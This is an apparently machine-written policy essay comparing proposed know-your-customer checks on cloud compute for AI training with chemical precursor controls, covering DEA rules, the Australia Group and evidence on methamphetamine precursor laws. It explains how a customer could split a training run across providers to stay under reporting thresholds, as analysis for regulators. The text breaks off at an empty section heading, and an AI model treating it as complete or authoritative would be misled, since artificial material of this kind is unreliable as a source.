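# Chemical precursor controls and know-your-customer rules as a model for AI computing power

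## The proposal to check who rents large amounts of computing power

Chemical precursor controls are laws that require companies selling certain chemicals to find out who is buying, keep records and tell the authorities about suspicious orders. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules put a similar duty on banks. Since 2023, several writers on AI policy have proposed the same kind of duty for companies that rent out the computers developers use to train large AI models. Most of these writers cite banks as the precedent, though a few cite the chemical trade.

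In all these trades, nearly all buyers are lawful, a few are dangerous, and the product alone is not enough to tell them apart. Officials see almost none of the sales, but each seller sees all of its own, knows roughly what each type of customer usually buys, and can refuse an order. KYC rules put this knowledge to use by legally requiring sellers to establish who the customer is, judge the risk, keep records and report suspicions.

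A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. The precursors that concern governments are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful civilian uses and harmful ones. Governments fear diversion, in which a lawfully sold good passes to an unlawful user. The United States has regulated drug precursors since 1988. The Australia Group, an informal association of governments, coordinates export controls on weapons precursors, and the European Union restricts the sale of chemicals that can be used to make explosives.

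In AI policy, "compute" usually means computing power and the chips that supply it. Training a model, the stage in which it learns from a large body of data, takes enormous amounts of compute. Engineers measure this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Few developers can afford to build their own data centres, so many rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure.

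### What Egan and Heim propose

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for KYC in the cloud computing market. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and Chinese organisations that could not lawfully import those chips could still use them remotely. Egan and Heim wanted to close that gap and let the US government see who was building the most capable models in the United States.

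Under the proposal, providers would have to check customers whose use of compute reaches a set threshold. The suggested threshold is the amount used to train the largest models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have crossed it. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly because it could become too high or too low. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which argues for lowering it, while a society that has learned to manage the risks could tolerate a higher one. Providers could apply the threshold without looking at anyone's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP.

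For a customer above the threshold, the provider would collect much of what a bank collects: proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, board members and a tax number. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's test, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company. The provider would check these details against government registries, get a broad statement of what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

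After signing a contract, providers would continue to monitor usage at a high level for signs that it no longer fits the customer's stated purpose. For instance, a customer who claimed only to be running a finished model might show a usage pattern typical of training. Providers would also report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Possible markers include a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day need. Providers would also record every decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold.

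The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to any customer who breaks the rules, and could fine providers that deliberately ignore their duties. A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt matching rules, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering. They concede that customers could otherwise move to countries that check less.

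### What banking taught them

Banking is an instructive model partly because its reporting rules worked badly at first. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the requirement from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Both reporting and evasion then rose sharply.

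The typical way to evade a threshold is structuring, which means splitting a payment into parts that each stay below it. Any publicly known threshold invites this. Egan and Heim credit the PATRIOT Act of 2001 with making structuring a crime, but Congress had already done so in 1986, the year after the Boston penalty. The earlier date rather strengthens their account, since it means structuring became a crime soon after the first serious enforcement.

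Shell companies are the other persistent problem, because a bank can verify a company's papers and still not know whose money it holds. Egan and Heim hoped a Treasury rule, due to start in January 2024, would help somewhat by making companies registered in the United States disclose their beneficial owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a cloud company checking an American shell company cannot count on an official record of who owns or controls it.

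Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expect compute checks to cost far less, since only a few large providers and a few very large customers would fall under them. This is plausible as long as the threshold stays near the compute needed for leading models. They also note that this amount was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold will cover more customers each year.

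They therefore conclude that regulators should impose real penalties early, carry out their own spot checks and consider paying whistleblowers. They also expect customers to split up their compute rentals to stay under the reporting threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure that a US executive order of October 2023 used for reporting. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Then:

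- one chip-hour yields 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP;
- the threshold equals 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18), or about 69 million chip-hours;
- over 100 days (2,400 hours), that is the work of some 29,000 chips.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) put the figure at about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a longer study of what compute providers could do for regulators. Their figures imply a slower chip, at roughly 6 × 10^14 operations a second, and they assume 34% utilization. Both estimates amount to a very large order.

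Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, to catch customers whose use grows after they sign up. If one provider hosts the whole run at a steady pace, the customer reaches the 50% warning on day 50, after about 35 million chip-hours, and the 80% warning on day 80. The provider then has 20 days to finish its checks before the customer reaches the threshold. If it has not finished by then, it must end the customer's access.

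Now let the customer divide the same run evenly among several providers that share no information.

| Providers | FLOP each one sees | Share of threshold | 50% warning | 80% warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100% | day 50 | day 80 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | day 100 | never |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 33% | never | never |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% | never | never |

If a customer splits the work among four providers, each rents out about 7,200 chips and records only a quarter of the threshold. None of them receives a warning, although the combined use is exactly what the scheme is meant to catch. Splitting the work among three providers would be enough to avoid a warning.

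Egan and Heim argue that developers want a single large cluster with fast links between the chips, because training involves constant exchange of data. Orders for such clusters, worth tens of millions of dollars, go through sales teams, so the provider knows about them in advance. Egan and Heim also expect customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, with few in between.

That reply is reasonable for ordinary customers, but it applies less well to one who is trying to hide. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each quarter of the run in the example costs about $35 million. A sales team would certainly handle an order that large, but it would have no legal duty to ask who the customer was. The technical half of the reply has also weakened. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind in which researchers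 trained large models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required, at comparable performance. As training across distant clusters becomes easier, a customer loses less by splitting the work.

Egan and Heim also reply that providers could share data. Competition law may be an obstacle, though they note that the US antitrust authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would detect a customer who signs up with every provider under one name, but it would find no match among four shell companies unless the providers had first identified the owner behind them. The defence against structuring therefore depends on the beneficial-owner check.

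Heim and colleagues also argue that each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and there may not be ten with enough chips. This works for a run of 10^27 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26, but not for a run that only just exceeds the threshold, as in the example. They also recommend that providers track the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who trains for 25 days with each of four providers in turn would be running 29,000 chips at once, which would stand out whatever the total. A customer who uses all four in parallel would not need to run that many with any one of them.

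Metered use can also overstate how much computing power went into a single model. Developers run many trials before and around a final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the finished model needed. A customer whose final run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without having trained any model that needed close to that much.

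### What a provider can see, and what it can switch off

Egan and Heim admit that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Cloud companies promise confidentiality, and some sell services designed to prevent them from seeing customers' data. Heavy use of compute alone does not show whether a customer is training a model or running one at scale, since both use a lot. Egan and Heim also admit that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute, including specialised ones that had already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023. They leave those to other safeguards because, they argue, a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports.

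Heim and colleagues, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers, find that a provider can establish how much compute a customer uses more easily than who the customer is or what the customer is doing, which are the matters KYC is supposed to settle. Providers already record usage for billing, and customers can hardly falsify those figures. Identity is the hardest to verify because much of the identifying information that providers collect can be forged, although Heim and colleagues think rigorous checks on a small number of very large customers are feasible. Purpose is somewhat easier to determine, since researchers have trained software to recognise types of AI work from technical traces such as chip activity, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. However, those tests used tidier conditions than a commercial data centre offers, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5%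 error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a lawful customer to a regulator.

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they have no outside seller, and others have close financial ties to the company that hosts them. Heim and colleagues see a strong incentive to collude on false reports in both cases, and suggest inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for the providers.

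A clear advantage of rented compute is that the provider can still control it after the sale. Egan and Heim point out that a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control its use, and that a buyer can combine many small, harmless-looking purchases into one powerful cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can reduce or stop access at any time, for instance when a new fact about the customer's owner comes to light or when relations between two countries change. For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would make American companies lose market share and push China towards its own suppliers, while metered access would let the United States monitor use and cut it off if necessary.

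The ability to shut off a customer's access is probably the best argument for applying controls through cloud providers, but it has a limit that Egan and Heim do not dwell on. Shutting off access stops a training run in progress but does nothing about a finished model that the customer has already copied to machines elsewhere. Learning later who the customer was may help investigators, but it doesn't recover the model, just as discovering a bad chemical sale late doesn't recover the chemicals.

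The contrast with exported chips may also narrow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose chips that must regularly obtain cryptographic permission to keep working and that shut down if moved to a forbidden country. They think manufacturers could add much of this through firmware, the low-level software on the chip, though they do not expect it to be perfectly secure. A government could then disable a chip after allowing its export, which it cannot do with a chemical precursor.

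### Who makes the comparison with chemicals

Egan and Heim draw their precedent entirely from banking, and their paper mentions chemistry only among the harms that AI models might assist. *Governing Through the Cloud* doesn't use chemical controls as a precedent either. Its examples of private companies that enforce public rules are banks, telephone and internet companies that retain customer data, and airlines that check passengers' identities and can deny boarding.

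Hendrycks and colleagues liken compute to chemical precursors and name the Australia Group as a model. They reason that states have kept terrible weapons rare by restricting the inputs, whether fissile material, precursors or biological agents, and that compute is the corresponding input for AI. They develop the comparison in detail only for uranium, saying that chips are as hard to make as uranium is to enrich, and that the quantity of compute matters to a model's ability as the quantity of fissile material matters to a bomb's yield. On chemicals, they do little more than name the group and state, without giving evidence, that export controls have helped to prevent catastrophes.

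These papers use chemical controls mainly to argue for tracking hardware. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were still there. Inspectors could use this system to check that every chip is where it should be, but not to find out who is renting them.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) contains the closest match to a customer check. It describes how the EU's rules on explosives precursors require suppliers to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents before the sale and report suspicious or unusually large purchases. It then suggests that companies offering general-purpose AI models might have to vet or license those who want to modify the models significantly. The model company would do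 the checking, one step further along the supply chain than the cloud company. The paper does not examine how well sellers comply with the EU rules or whether the checks have stopped anyone.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a worldwide system that can halt the training of very large models. They use banking as the precedent for checking cloud customers, citing the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 over failures in its customer checks. For the supply of chips, they draw on the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for manufacturing controlled drugs.

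The reader therefore has to put together the full comparison between a chemical supplier vetting its buyers and a cloud company vetting those who rent its machines. Williams and colleagues describe the kind of check a chemical supplier makes, but the seller in their case is not a cloud company. Egan and Heim do write about cloud companies, though they base their check on the one banks use.

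## The US law on drug precursors and its measured effects

American chemical companies have had to check their buyers since 1989, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began applying the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988. Illegal drug laboratories, especially those making methamphetamine, had multiplied during the 1980s. American firms were also exporting solvents and other chemicals in bulk to cocaine-producing countries, where a significant amount ended up in illegal laboratories.

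The DEA borrows the term "know your customer" from banking to describe sellers' duty to check buyers. Its "Know Your Customer" policy, described in the *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022), a guide for the trade, tells sellers to verify their customers' identities and learn what they normally buy, so that they notice unusual orders. In a notice to businesses, *Proof of Identity (Know Your Customer)* (2023), the DEA uses the two terms in the title for the same requirement. The idea is older than both documents. An archived DEA web page, *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting*, passes on advice from a task force that met in 1997.

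### One order, step by step

The law applies to "listed" chemicals. List I contains chemicals important to making an illegal drug, and List II contains others that drug makers use, such as solvents. The DEA regulation *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* sets out most of the seller's duties. In July 2026, its text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) had 42 entries on List I and 11 on List II.

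Suppose a perfume company wants to buy an aroma chemical that is on List I and has a threshold of 4 kilograms. The distributor must already hold a DEA registration, which it renews every year. Before registering a distributor, DEA staff visit its premises, ask for lists of its suppliers and customers, and review how it would spot a suspicious order. A firm that handles only List II chemicals doesn't have to register, but it must keep the same kind of records as a registered firm.

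The perfume company orders 3 kilograms on the 4th of the month, which is below the threshold and triggers no duties on its own. On the 20th it orders another 2 kilograms. The DEA adds up a customer's purchases over each calendar month, and the total of 5 kilograms makes this a "regulated transaction". A distributor with several branches must also have a system to detect a customer who buys a little from each. But the regulation does not require the distributor to find out what the customer bought from other companies, and the same gap lets a developer split a training run among cloud providers.

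The 1988 act called for thresholds that took account of the quantities lawful users normally buy. Now 22 of the 42 List I entries, including the main methamphetamine and fentanyl precursors, have no threshold, so every sale is regulated. By contrast, for three common solvents, the DEA does not add up repeat purchases within the United States to see whether they reach the threshold.

In a regulated transaction, the distributor must see documents that prove the buyer's identity and verify that the company exists. The regulation still suggests checking the telephone directory, the credit bureau or the Chamber of Commerce, while the 2023 notice adds online searches, social media and a check of the location. The distributor also keeps a list of the buyer's employees who may place orders, and may ship only when one of them has done so. GFS Chemicals, for example, refuses in its *DEA Form* to sell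 listed chemicals to a customer who has not supplied this list. Individuals and cash buyers must sign and show a driver's licence and one other form of identification. The rules on proof of identity do not require a seller to find out who owns the buying company or to obtain evidence of what it will make.

The distributor then records the date, the quantity, the method of delivery, the names and addresses of both parties and the identification it saw. It keeps the record for two years, and the DEA may inspect and copy it.

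If the quantity is extraordinary, the method of payment or delivery is uncommon, or anything else suggests an unlawful use, the distributor must tell the local DEA office as early as it can, preferably well before the sale is complete. It must then file a written report within 15 days. The regulation does not require the distributor to refuse the sale unless the DEA has already given it a description of the buyer and has not approved the transaction. However, the 1988 act set a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for exporting a listed chemical with reasonable cause to believe that it would go into illegal drugs.

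If the perfume company is abroad, the distributor must normally notify the DEA 15 days before shipping, which gives the agency time to stop the shipment. If it does, the distributor can demand a hearing. Imports also require notice, and under the eCFR's import rules they may proceed only after the DEA has issued a transaction number.

Under the act, a foreign buyer becomes a regular customer when the first 15-day notice expires without an objection from the government, and later shipments to that buyer need no waiting period. The DEA's definition requires at least one shipment in the past six months or two in the past year, to a business with a fixed street address, and it excludes brokers. Regular status therefore depends on a history of trade and doesn't require proof of how the buyer used earlier shipments. The government can withdraw this status, and the statute, as reproduced on OpenJurist,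 also allows a rule that restores the 15-day wait for all exports of a chemical to a particular country. American brokers who arrange sales between two foreign countries have the duties of an exporter under the same statute.

### Gaps and repairs, 1988 to 2010

The original act covered 20 chemicals and exempted any medicine that a company could lawfully market. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the main methamphetamine precursors of the time, are also ingredients of cold and allergy medicines, so the exemption left a large source open. The DEA's manual and *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) both report that each later amendment closed one source and methamphetamine producers moved to another that the law left open.

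| Act | What it brought under control | Where supply moved next |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk chemicals, including ephedrine powder | Ephedrine tablets sold as medicine |
| 1993 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient; registration of all List I handlers | Pseudoephedrine medicines |
| 1996 | Medicines containing pseudoephedrine, in sales above 24 grams | Retail packs that remained exempt |
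| 2000 | Retail sales above 9 grams, but still not blister packs | Ordinary cold medicines from shops |
| 2005 | All retail sales of these medicines | Groups of buyers, and imported methamphetamine |

The last of these, the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, extended the customer check to retail sales. Since September 2006, shops have had to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and buyers have had to show identification and sign a logbook. A customer may buy at most 3.6 grams of each chemical in a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The act also introduced national quotas for the chemicals. Amendments in 2008 and 2010 made electronic logbooks easier to use and required mail-order sellers to train their staff and certify that they follow the rules.

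Trade abroad shifted in a similar way. After the 1988 act, American exports to cocaine-producing countries fell, and exports from other countries replaced them. The United States then pressed other governments to adopt their own controls, on the basis of a 1988 United Nations convention.

### The federal rules of 1989 to 1997

As evidence that the 1988 act worked, the DEA cites a drop in the number of laboratories police seized in the three years after it took effect. Researchers have since looked for effects on the drug itself. A shortage of precursors should make production more expensive, and a higher price should lead people to use less.

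Cunningham and Liu (2003) measured the effects of four federal rules on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states. Admissions fell sharply after three of the rules: by 35% in California after the 1989 rule, by 48% to 71% after the August 1995 rule, and by 38% to 61% after the October 1997 rule. These effects almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, compared these results with other data. The 1989 price data were consistent with an effect, since methamphetamine rose from $219 to $250 per pure gram over nine months, but they suspected that other causes explained part of the fall in admissions. National emergency-room cases involving methamphetamine fell by 40% in the following year, but cases involving other drugs also fell by 25%, at a time when the US and Colombian governments were attacking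 the cocaine trade. A general decline does not explain the drop in 1995, because cases involving other drugs rose slightly. The share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine also dropped, from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The evidence for an effect in 1997 was weak, since the share of arrestees testing positive fell in only one of the five cities with the highest rates.

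The clearest case is the government's closure of major precursor suppliers in mid-1995, which Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied in *The War on Drugs*. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and the other measures were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

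Reuter and Caulkins had found no rise in price in 1995. The most likely explanation is that Dobkin and Nicosia used data from California, as The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* points out, and a four-month spike in one region can disappear in a national series.

It is harder to say which measure caused the drop. Cunningham and Liu credit the rule of August 1995, while Dobkin and Nicosia credit the action against suppliers, and the two came so close together that their effects are hard to separate in hospital figures. If the closures caused most of the drop, the best result in the record is evidence for acting against a few large suppliers, but only weak evidence for having every seller check every buyer. Dobkin and Nicosia, in a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market".

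### Retail limits and domestic laboratories

Researchers could test the effects of limits on cold medicines more reliably because states introduced them at different times. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed such laws, before or alongside the federal act. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared monthly changes in states with a law to changes in states without one yet, after allowing for each state's trend. The comparison matters because the number of laboratories was already falling nationwide before most of the laws began.

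The laws cut the number of laboratories found by police by an estimated 36%, or about five per state each month from an average of 13.9. Small and medium laboratories accounted for most of the drop. The estimated drop for the largest laboratories was 22%, which was not statistically significant. Domestic production capacity, calculated from how much each laboratory could make, fell by about a quarter. The true effect on the number of laboratories may have been somewhat larger, because some police forces used the new logbooks to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed.

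The supply of methamphetamine did not measurably change. The average price had been $49 a gram, and the estimated effects on it ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, none distinguishable from zero. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall, nor did drug arrests. The DEA estimated that laboratories with a capacity of less than ten pounds supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and imports from Mexico were growing as the laws took effect. Dobkin and colleagues still count the drop in laboratories as a success, because laboratories poison and sometimes burn the places where they operate.

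GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that police discoveries of laboratories and their waste declined through 2007 and then rose again. Producers had changed their methods and begun recruiting groups of people who each bought no more than the legal limit of medicine. Some states had linked pharmacies through electronic tracking, which can stop one person from buying at several shops. According to Houck (2013), in *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*, the auditors concluded that tracking helped to enforce the limits but did not reduce the number of laboratories, because the groups' purchases were in different people's names.

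Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. GAO auditors said this appeared to have contributed to a fall in the number of drug laboratories, according to Drug Store News' *GAO issues report on the impact PSE sales restrictions have* (2013).

These studies disagree in large part because they measure different outcomes. A rule can close local laboratories and leave drug users unaffected if imports replace the lost supply. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, studied the federal act of 2000 and a California law. They found some evidence of an effect on domestic production, but also evidence that prices fell, purity rose and more people entered treatment. Their results changed with the statistical model and the places they used for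 comparison.

A comparison between states also removes the effect of anything that happened in all of them at once, including any change in the supply from Mexico. That supply came under pressure when Mexico began to control imports of pseudoephedrine in 2005 and banned them in 2008. Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010) reports an estimate that the 2005 controls reduced voluntary admissions for treatment in Mexico by 12%, with an effect in Texas too. According to *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs*, US hospital stays related to amphetamines fell from about 84,000 in 2005 to 55,000 in 2008, then rose to 206,000 by 2015. Controls in both countries may have contributed to the fall, although these totals cannot show whether they did.

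### The cost to lawful buyers

Far less is known about the rules' downsides. Reuter and Caulkins complained in 2003 that nobody had weighed the benefits against the burden on companies and the loss of useful medicines. They also argued that a rule that is justified at first may not be later, because sellers must keep checking customers every year while the benefit shrinks as traffickers adapt.

The best-known estimates of what a nationwide prescription requirement for pseudoephedrine would do come from a study backed by the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, the trade body for makers of over-the-counter medicines. It estimated that use of pseudoephedrine products would drop by 83%, that roughly 60 million people would not seek treatment for colds or allergies, and that states would lose $219.2 million in tax revenue over ten years. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine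 Approach* (2013) reports these estimates and the reply from supporters of the requirement that methamphetamine costs more than the lost tax. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at the states that already required prescriptions and described the effect on consumers as unclear and the effect on the health system as limited.

### Imported methamphetamine and unlisted substitutes

The DEA's 2022 manual attributes most of the current methamphetamine supply to production in Mexico and a much smaller amount to small laboratories in the United States. Department of Homeland Security figures, reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine-Type Stimulants*, show that officers seized 67,000 kilograms of methamphetamine at ports of entry in 2021, the most since at least 2011. Domestic diversion has not ended. In May 2025, the DEA notice *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine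 Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* warned companies that criminals were still looking for sources.

Methamphetamine's purity and price show no sign of scarcity. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cites an average purity of 91.3% among street dealers, barely below the 95.2% among high-level suppliers. From police data, he estimates a price of about $46 for a single gram and $5.50 a gram by the kilogram. Twenty years earlier, Dobkin and colleagues had found an average of $49 a gram, using a different source. Adjusted for inflation, the drug is almost certainly cheaper than it was before the retail limits.

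An American distributor can check only its own customers. When a foreign company sells precursors to a foreign laboratory without an American broker, nobody in the transaction has a duty under the 1988 act, so control depends on the laws of the countries involved.

Fentanyl makes the problem harder because so little of it is needed. Caulkins calculates that an ounce of nearly pure powder is enough for about 14,000 counterfeit pills. A threshold in kilograms would miss quantities that matter, which is a good reason for the DEA not to have set thresholds for most fentanyl precursors.

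Producers can also switch to a related chemical that is not on the list. To add a chemical, the DEA must publish a proposal at least 30 days before the final rule, and sellers of that chemical have none of the duties that come with listing until the rule takes effect. The DEA amended the list twice between 2008 and 2019, and eight times between April 2020 and April 2026. The list grew from 20 chemicals in 1988 to 47 by the time of the 2022 manual and 53 by July 2026.

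Several of the newer entries cover a family of compounds, so a small change to a molecule no longer takes it off the list. One fentanyl-precursor entry extends to several classes of derivative in any combination, "whenever the existence of such is possible". This closes some gaps before anyone uses them, but sellers may have to work out whether a compound that the regulation never names belongs to a listed family. Regulators still need a new rule to control a substitute from outside the family.

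## Controls on weapons precursors and the end users they missed

The American drug law leaves most decisions about a doubtful customer to the seller. For chemicals that could be used to make weapons, many governments decide themselves by requiring a licence for each export.

Several countries introduced export controls on chemical weapons precursors in 1984, after United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained some of the materials through lawful trade. The rules differed between countries, and buyers soon tried to get round them. The Australia Group's *History* says Australia then proposed that these countries align their rules. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, and the group has met regularly since.

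The Australia Group has no treaty, and its members take on no legal obligations. They agree by consensus on common lists of goods, and each applies the lists through its own law. The group's *Background Paper*, written around 1999, counted 54 precursors under licence, and the group's *Activities* page now lists 89. Other lists cover chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, and diseases of people, animals and plants. A change to a list binds no company until a government writes it into national law, which can be slow. The United States adopted changes from the group's June 2023 meeting in a rule published 18 months later, in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

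The Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. India, which joined in 2018, is the newest member, and neither China nor Russia belongs. Countries outside the group can declare that they follow its guidelines. Kazakhstan was the only one to do so until Albania and Montenegro did the same in 2025, according to the Australia Group (2026). The Australia Group (2025) announced additions to its lists in July 2025. It issued its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) that October and a new list of chemical equipment in March 2026, then reported further updates in June 2026.

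### From enquiry to delivery

Suppose a chemical company in a member country receives an order for 20 tonnes of a listed precursor. The end user, the firm that will use the chemical, is a textile dyer abroad. The order comes through a trading company in a third country, and the seller has never dealt with either company.

The seller starts by judging whether the order is plausible. The Australia Group's *Awareness-Raising Guide* tells companies to check whether the stated use fits the chemical, the customer's business and the customer's capacity to process the quantity ordered. Warning signs include a customer that is not listed in any company register or trade directory, cannot name firms it has dealt with before, or offers an unusually high price. Other signs are vague descriptions of the goods, transport routes that make no geographical sense and demands for excessive secrecy about the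 destination. The guide urges manufacturers to know their customers "to the greatest extent possible" before signing a contract.

The seller then applies for a licence. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the seller's government considers whether the dyer's stated use makes sense, whether anyone in the deal has a record of illegal procurement, and whether the dyer has diverted an earlier shipment. It also looks at the export controls of every country on the route. Where appropriate, the trading company must be able to supply an authenticated end-user certificate naming the importer and the final user. Before approving the sale, the seller's government should be satisfied that the dyer does not intend to re-export the chemical or that the dyer's government would control any re-export. Otherwise, it should obtain an assurance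 that nobody will pass the chemical to a third country without its consent.

Members also tell each other about refusals. If one member has refused an export, another must consult it before licensing an essentially identical one, but may still grant the licence. The guidelines define "essentially identical" as the same chemical going to the same consignee. A buyer refused in one country can therefore apply in another through a new company, and the applications will not match unless officials discover who is behind both. Cloud providers comparing customer lists would have the same problem with shell companies.

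A catch-all control could still apply if the precursor were not on the list. The seller would need authorisation if its government had told it that the goods might be meant for chemical or biological weapons. A seller that already knew of such a purpose would have to notify the government, which would then decide whether to require a licence. The catch-all covers unlisted substitutes, but only if someone knows or suspects what they are for. The duty to consult does not apply to refusals under the catch-all.

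The guidelines do not require anyone to visit the buyer after the chemical has shipped. Some governments, including the US government, send officials to inspect buyers after delivery. Elsewhere, the buyer's promises in the end-user certificate may go unchecked.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention adds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, binds its 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules, each with its own trade rules.

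| Schedule | Contents | Export to another member | Export to a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and their closest precursors | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with advance notice | Forbidden |
| 2 | Other high-risk chemicals with limited commercial use | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Forbidden since 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Allowed for peaceful purposes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

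The treaty's end-use certificate is different from the end-user certificate in a licence application. The importing country's government signs the treaty's certificate, promising that the chemicals will be used peacefully and not re-transferred, and listing the quantities and end users. The treaty requires this certificate only for exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, and the only non-members are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A licensing office in an Australia Group country can ask for an end-user certificate for exports to any destination. The group's precursor list also includes chemicals that are not in any of the treaty's schedules. Most checks on individual customers therefore take place under national licensing laws.

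### One factory, two wars' worth of middlemen

Alcolac, a Baltimore manufacturer, sold thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and textile dyes that is also a precursor of mustard gas. In the late 1980s, middlemen bought it for both sides of the Iran-Iraq War.

*Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, gives the most detailed account of what Alcolac knew. Kurdish victims of Iraqi gas attacks had sued the company, and the judges assumed their allegations were true for the purpose of the appeal. According to that account, US customs and State Department officials had specifically warned Alcolac about the export restrictions. In late 1987 the company still filled an order for 120 tons from Colimex, a German firm, which was about ten times larger than any order it had received before. The chemical went to Iran through Singapore.

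JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*, a news report from the time, gives a different ending. It says two earlier shipments totalling 90 tons got through, but customs officers intercepted the 120 tons, replaced the chemical with water and followed the cargo. An Iranian diplomat in Bonn had arranged all three purchases.

Alcolac also sold more than a million pounds of thiodiglycol to NuKraft Mercantile, a Brooklyn company that had never bought from it. The victims alleged that Alcolac knew NuKraft was a shell company set up to send the chemical through Europe to buyers elsewhere. Shipping documents named customers in Western Europe, but JTA reported that three of the four shipments went on to Jordan and that officials believed Iraq was the real destination.

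If the allegations are right, Alcolac had enough information to refuse both customers and sold to them anyway. Customs officers had begun to examine chemical exports more closely after learning that West German firms had supplied a suspected poison-gas plant in Libya, and they noticed Alcolac because its records described destinations vaguely. In February 1989 Alcolac pleaded guilty to one count of violating export law over the Colimex order, but prosecutors did not charge it over NuKraft. The victims' lawsuit failed because the victims had not alleged enough to show that Alcolac sold the chemical in order to help Iraq's attacks.

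### The man who supplied Iraq

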